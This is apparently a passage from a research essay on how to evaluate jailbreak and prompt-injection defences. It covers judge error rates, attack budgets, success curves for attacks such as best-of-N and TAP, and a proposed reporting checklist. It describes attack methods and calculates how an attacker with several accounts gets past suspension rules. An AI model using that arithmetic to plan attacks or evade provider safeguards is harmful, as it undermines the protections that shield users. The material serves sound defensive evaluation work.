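That 16% is far above the 1% in the example, but it does not belong in the same formula. The responses came from many different attacks and probably include more borderline cases than an ordinary search produces. Most failed calls return a plain refusal, which a judge should seldom mistake for a success. Errors are also likely to cluster on particular requests, which slows their growth.

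Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked at the errors that attacks collect in practice. They ran several attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but its counts and its distribution of scores support this reading.)

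The best-of-N attack gained the most from these errors because it makes so many attempts. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This is reasonable if each request has one flagged response, but it lowers the rate too much if each has many. With ten flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

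Hughes and colleagues still found a high success rate for best-of-N after checking every flagged response by hand, so the later study's results do not mean that the attack works only by fooling judges. The human labels in the later study cover only responses that a judge had already flagged, so they cannot show how many real successes the judge missed.

### When the judge decides the ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and graded the responses with three judges. The simplest judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier. The third is Qwen3 30B, given written instructions to check whether a response is specific and convincing. The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

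| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. A review of the responses selected from Vicuna found that in 31 of 50 cases the model had only translated the request back into English. This explains the disagreement, because such a response contains neither a refusal nor any help. The third judge is the most plausible for this attack, but it is not always stricter than the classifier, since it gave DeepInception and persuasive rewording much higher rates. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the third judge against human labels, and two of the attacks used that judge's model to write or score their prompts.

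They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and collected 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3 30B. The 100% rate means only that every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent.

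An informal manual review, based on one author's judgement, put the true figure at about 42%. If that is roughly right, the fixed-budget test with one answer missed a real weakness, and the one with 100 answers and a poor judge made it look more than twice as large. A constant chance of about 0.5% per answer, as in the opening example, would give a similar figure (39%) over 100 answers.

One ranking also reversed when the number of tries changed. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could generate at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

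Stronger judges reduce these problems but don't remove them. Even with Franco's panel of five models, the success rate depended on how many of them had to agree. The next table combines TAP with the persuasive rewording attack.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
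| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

The same responses give Opus 4.8 a success rate of 10.4% or 1.4%, depending on the rule for counting a success. Fable 5 is the most resistant under every rule, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but the ranking of the other two models changes with the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the five judges, accepted only 20% of the flagged responses, while the other four accepted between 58% and 67%, so a unanimous verdict depends largely on that one model.

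### Is a delay worth having?

Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should not restrict the attacker's computation. They follow the practice of computer security, where a tester assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the defence instead of the attacker's limits. They accept that a defence can rest on the cost of breaking it, as encryption does. But the cost must then be beyond what current technology can deliver, and a day's work for a cluster of graphics chips is not enough. (Their own search did have a limit, of 800 queries per task.)

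Ehghaghi and colleagues, who argue for counting computation, take the opposite view. They reason that real attackers compare an attack's cost with its gain, so making attacks expensive could protect a system, just as making them fail can.

Their position has a weakness, because a test measures only the effort that its own attacks require. They used three general attacks with at most ten steps, none designed for a particular defence, and they acknowledge that attacks adapted to the defence would probably do better. A developer who claims only to slow attackers down still needs to test with the kind of tuned attack that Nasr and colleagues used, because the defence may otherwise delay only attackers who have not studied it.

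The unlimited test can also mislead, because it can hide a defence's real benefit. In the human competition, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions on one task from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though people eventually broke every combination of task and defence. If each submission succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would need about 575 submissions instead of 20 for a 90% chance of at least one success. These figures are rough, since participants also kept submitting after a success to win a prize for the shortest prompt. On five of six models, the share of successful submissions was higher with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. The filter is unlikely to have caused that, so differences in participants' skill or practice probably affect these rates too. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

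Which position applies depends on what one success is worth and whether anyone can interrupt the search. Testing without a limit is right where a single success does lasting harm, such as yielding weapon instructions that the attacker can copy and share. It is also right where the attacker can reuse a successful prompt, or can run an open model on private hardware, where no provider can notice the failed attempts. At a hypothetical 2 cents per call, the delay in the opening example raises the cost of a 90% chance of success from 90 cents to $9.20, which will not deter a serious attacker.

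A delay is worth more where the attacker must search again for every harmful act and gains little from each, as with spam or petty fraud. It is also worth more where the provider watches for failed attempts. Suppose the provider closes an account after any failed call with a probability of 2%. If a call succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

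$$\frac{p}{p+0.02\,(1-p)}.$$

The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 72% at a success rate of 5% per call and 20% at 0.5%, however many calls they make. The defence now does more than delay attackers, because most lose their account before they succeed. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, succeeds against the defended target 89% of the time. The same defence therefore protects a service much better when new accounts are hard to get.

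## What should a defence evaluation report about the attacker's budget?

An evaluator who runs a search against a defended model usually has most of the information needed to avoid the errors described so far, because the program can log every call, every verdict and the reason each search stopped. Publishing only a success rate discards nearly all of this information. The table lists what to publish instead and the mistake each item prevents.

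| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Success rates at every budget up to the limit, with and without the defence | A defence that only delays attacks looks like one that stops them |
| Calls to the target, the attacker model and the judges, counted separately | An attack that does most of its work before contacting the target looks cheap |
| Search settings, restarts and the stopping rule | Readers cannot tell how large the attack was, or whether a curve flattened because the search had stopped |
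| What the attacker saw | Readers cannot tell ordinary calls from calls that came with the defence's own scores |
| Tuning before the counted run | An attack that took weeks to develop seems to succeed in one call |
| Success of the plain request, sent equally often | The attack gets credit for successes that repetition alone would have produced |
| The final judge, its definition of success and its error rate | False alarms add up over many calls |
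| Searches that stopped early, and why | Interrupted searches count as successes for the defence |
| The number of requests, how the evaluator chose them, and an interval | Three successes look like a precise percentage |

### Testing the attack on the undefended model

Results without the defence give a baseline and show whether the attack was effective. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RETA, a defence that trains an AI agent to check each action against the user's task. They tested it with six adaptive attacks, including TAP, on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and email while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads.

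The RETA evaluation used cases in which at least one fixed template had already succeeded against the undefended agent. Yet on the undefended Qwen3 4B, the adaptive attacks succeeded in only 32.1% of these cases on average, and the best of them in 57.5%. Trying all the fixed templates should have succeeded more often. RETA cut the average to 2.9%, a large improvement, but the attacks were weak to begin with. Readers can see that weakness only because the paper includes the undefended results.

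### Restarts, tuning and plain requests

The search rules can greatly change an attack's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues cut the limit from 50 target calls to ten and ruled out restarts, the success rate of CoA, which backtracks repeatedly, fell from 81.1% to 45.9% against GPT-5. XTeaming, which restarts with new strategies, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo stayed at about 24%. If a report gives only the attack's name, readers can't tell which rules were used.

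The definition of success mattered even more in some cases. FITD's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% by its own judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, so the stricter rule reversed their ranking. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how useful the answers are. In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues therefore also score the first successful response to each request from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. If the attack never succeeds, they score its last response instead.

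Tuning belongs in a separate entry because attackers can spread its cost over many requests. If an attacker spends *T* target calls on tuning and then *B* calls on each of *R* requests, the cost per request is

$$B + \frac{T}{R}.$$

If tuning takes 60,000 calls, it adds 300 calls per request for an attacker with 200 requests, but 60,000 for an attacker with only one. Readers can calculate this for any attacker if the report gives *T* and *B* separately.

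Plain requests are a useful control only if the target's replies vary as they would for ordinary users. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, because a deterministic setting hides failures that appear only in some replies. The evaluation by He, Wang and colleagues ran entirely at temperature 0, where repeating a plain request would add nothing.

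The evaluator should compute intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single calls, because calls on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator draws a new set of requests at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each budget forms the interval. To compare a defended and an undefended target, the evaluator should draw the same requests for both.

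### How large should the largest budget be?

An evaluator can base the limit on what the provider allows. If the provider suspends an account after about 50 refused prompts and an attacker can open 20 accounts, the attacker gets about 1,000 calls. A test up to that limit supports a claim about attackers on this service while the provider enforces the rule. The claim doesn't apply to other services or to open models that attackers run themselves.

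Evaluators can also base the limit on what a likely attacker can afford. An attacker willing to spend $50 on one request could make 2,500 calls at a hypothetical 2 cents per call. A test with that limit supports a claim about attackers who would spend that much, and the report should give the price per call so that readers can update the number of calls when prices fall.

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) study attackers who train a copy of a model on its answers. They argue that the number of queries depends on the attacker's money, the provider's limits and the attacker's skill at getting round those limits, and they warn that this number doesn't fully describe an attacker. For example, one defence alters a model's answers to make them poor training material. When Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the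 answers before training, the copy performed much better than the defence's original evaluation had suggested, without any extra queries.

A third option is to keep raising the budget until the attack success rate levels off. The evaluator should fix the stopping rule in advance, such as ending the test when doubling the budget breaks no more requests. Suppose 60 requests are unbroken after 500 calls and all 60 are still unbroken after 1,000. By the rule of three, the chance that a similar request would break between 500 and 1,000 calls is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. With only ten unbroken requests, the limit would be 26%, so a flat curve from a small test is weak evidence.

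Even a convincingly flat curve shows only that this attack gains little from more calls. Other attackers may still succeed, as people did where the search by Nasr and colleagues had levelled off. For a commercial service, the limit is therefore best based on the attacker's likely means, and evaluators should report whether the curve was still rising at that limit. If one success could do great harm, or attackers can run the model themselves, no practical limit represents the worst attacker. The developer can then claim only that the defence withstood the effort spent attacking it.

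### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's system cards include prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts. The table collects figures from VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the general tests and the attack tool used on Opus 4.8.

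| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | General, very strong attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% at 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 7.03% at 1 |
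| Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 2.09% at 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | General | 5.5% at 15 |
| Opus 5 | General | 2.0% at 15 |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

These figures are much more informative than a single rate. A reader who saw only the first figure for Opus 4.6 would not guess that the attack eventually succeeds in most scenarios. Extrapolating from the one-attempt rate can also be misleading. If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, the 4.7% success rate against Opus 4.5 at one attempt would rise to 38% at ten and 99% at 100. The measured rate was close to 38% at ten attempts but far below 99% at 100.

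The figures are hard to compare between models because the largest number of attempts was 100 for one model, 200 for the next and 15 for a later one. In coding, Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed on 7% of single attempts. Either the newer model is weaker or the attacker was stronger, and we can't tell which from these two results. Testing both models with the same attack would settle it.

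A report should also give the number of scenarios. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If there were only 14 scenarios, the attack succeeded in just three fewer with the safeguards at 200 attempts. For Opus 5's browser agent, zero successes in 129 scenarios are still consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3% for the same attack.

A report also has to identify the version of the target, because one model can have several sets of safeguards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Running the same search on both, up to the same budget, could measure how much protection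 the extra safeguards add.

The total computation that OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 is evidence of serious effort, but it does not show how the attack success rate grows from one try to 100 on the same request. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes the section on prompt injection in the GPT-5.6 system card as short. Outside tests can fill some of the gaps. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse than Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

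Willison also warns that one system's survival of about 6,000 attempts is no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Developers who publish such totals should therefore also describe who was attacking and how.

### What defence papers publish

Academic papers on defences vary just as much. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a defence for language models that write by repeatedly refining a whole draft instead of adding one word at a time. A policy for each task lists what the agent may do, such as which tools it may use and whom it may contact, and CoDA removes forbidden choices at every refinement. *SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits incoming text into blocks and uses a small model to remove any that contain unauthorised instructions. The table compares how these two papers and the RETA paper report their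 adaptive attacks.

| | CoDA | RETA | SpanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per case | 100 different queries | 80 to 260 queries for four attacks; settings only for TAP and one other | Not stated |
| Effect of budget | Full curve | Median iterations of successful attacks | Not shown |
| Undefended agent under the same attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intervals in the main results | No | No | No |

The CoDA paper comes closest to meeting the checklist. With human-checked policies, the attack never succeeded within 100 queries, while against the undefended agent it succeeded more often as the budget grew. Each query is a complete task in which the agent may call its model several times, so 100 queries can mean several hundred target calls.

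Cardei and colleagues argue that more queries would not help the attacker, because the policy is fixed before the attacker's text arrives and applies however that text is worded. This argument is good if the policy is right and the software enforces it correctly. The budget then matters mainly for finding mistakes in the policy. When language models wrote the policies without human checks, the attack succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios. The attacker never saw those policies, and an attacker who could see them could look directly for harmful actions that they allow. A larger test that shows the attacker the automatically written policies would reveal more than another test of human-checked policies in which no attack succeeds.

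RETA's paper lists its settings in detail, but its headline figure averages six attacks with different query budgets. Its version of TAP uses a branching factor of 3, a width of 5 and a depth of 5, which allows 3 + 9 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 57 target calls, while another attack makes up to 260 queries. An attacker could try all six. Against RETA on Qwen3 4B, the attacks succeeded in one, two, three, zero, zero and one of the 40 cases. Together they broke between three (7.5%) and seven (17.5%) cases, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Even 7.5% is well above the published average of 2.9%. The best single attack's three successes in 40 have a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 20%.

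The same paper reports that successful attacks took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign, a rival defence. Those medians are based on only seven successful attacks against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, out of 240 searches against each. He, Wang and colleagues also note that an iteration means something different in each attack.

SpanGuard's abstract reports an attack success rate of 0.32%, measured with fixed templates. Two adaptive searches had success rates of 12.9% and 0%. All ten rates in the paper's table of adaptive results match whole numbers of successes out of 31, so the test probably had 31 cases. If so, the 12.9% is four successes, with an interval of about 4% to 30%, and the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 9%. Wang and colleagues describe SpanGuard as competitive with another defence that had a rate of 9.7% in the first search,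 which would be a difference of one case. The paper does not state the number of queries, so readers cannot tell whether the searches were short or long.

### A filled-in report

This example describes an imaginary filter, F, on a model, M. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Model M with filter F on its responses, default temperature, account suspension switched off for the test |
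| Requests | 200, drawn at random from a set of 2,000 |
| Attack | TAP with *b* = 3, *w* = 5 and *d* = 5, at most 57 target calls per tree, restarting from the original request |
| Largest budget | 1,000 target calls per request, for an attacker with 20 accounts and about 50 calls on each |
| What the attacker saw | Delivered responses and a full description of F, but no scores |
| Tuning | 80 hours of expert work and 60,000 target calls for each version of the target, on 50 other requests |
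| Mean calls per request with F | 708 to the target, 1,150 to the attacker model, 1,858 to the judges |
| Mean calls per request without F | 152 to the target, 247 to the attacker model, 399 to the judges |
| Stopping rule | A person checks each reply that the search judge accepts, and the search resumes after a false alarm |
| Judging errors with F | People confirmed 72 of 91 accepted replies. They also read the ten highest-scoring replies from each failed search and found no missed successes |
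| Unsuccessful searches with F | 121 reached the limit, and 7 stopped earlier because of technical errors |

The next table gives the success rates, with 95% intervals in brackets for the searches. A full report would plot every budget in between.

| | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, without F | 6% (3–10%) | 41% (34–48%) | 78% (72–83%) | 91% (86–94%) |
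| Search, with F | 0.5% (0.1–3%) | 4% (2–8%) | 17% (12–23%) | 36% (30–43%) |
| Plain request, without F | 1% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| Plain request, with F | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

The strongest claim that these results support is the following:

> On requests like those tested, filter F lowers the success rate of a tuned tree search from about 78% to 17% at 100 calls per request, and from about 91% to 36% at 1,000. The attacker knows how F works but sees only delivered responses.

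The developer could add that with F, the search needs at least roughly 100 times as many calls to break 41% of requests. It reached that level within ten calls without F, but had broken only 36% after 1,000 calls with F. The multiple is approximate because the intervals for the two percentages overlap.

The developer could not claim that F "blocks 96% of attacks", because that is true only at ten calls. The results also don't put an upper limit on the success rate at 10,000 calls, since the rate with F more than doubled between 100 and 1,000 calls. The seven interrupted searches matter little, because the final rate would have been 39.5% even if all of them had succeeded.

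### Cost, misuse and false precision

Long searches are expensive, and a good defence raises the cost because fewer searches end early. The test of F used about 141,600 target calls, or $2,800 at 2 cents each, excluding the cost of the other models and the people. Testing agents can cost much more because each query is a whole task, which is why He, Wang and colleagues used 40 cases instead of 420.

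Much of the checklist adds almost no expense, because the curve comes from the same run as its last point. An evaluator can also save money by taking only some requests to the largest budget. In the example, the evaluator could run all 200 requests to 100 calls and then continue with a random 50 of the 166 that remained. This would take at most 200 × 100 + 50 × 900 = 65,000 calls, less than half the original number. If the attack succeeded on 23% of those 50, the estimate at 1,000 calls would be 17% + 83% × 23%, or about 36%. The interval would widen from about ±7 percentage points to about ±10. The 50 must be a random sample, because hand-picked vulnerable requests would not represent the rest.

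A detailed report could also help attackers. They could compare budget curves to find the model that is easiest to break, and use an exact suspension threshold to decide when to change accounts. The first risk seems small, since attackers can learn much the same by trying, and the comparison helps customers and regulators, who usually can't run such tests themselves. The second risk is a good reason to publish the budget without the exact suspension rule behind it. The report can give success rates and call counts without including working prompts. The developer can share the prompts, and any unpublished details of the attack, with an independent reviewer.

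The most serious objection is that percentages and intervals make the results look more certain than they are. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. A better attack could move the whole curve by far more than seven points, as the tuned attacks of Nasr and colleagues suggest. Leaving the intervals out would not fix this, because readers would then take 36% as exact. It is better to print the number of successes beside each percentage, repeat the search to see how much the result varies, and give the strongest attack's result instead of an average. The claim should also name the attack, as the claim for F does, so that readers don't mistake it for a limit on what other attackers could achieve.
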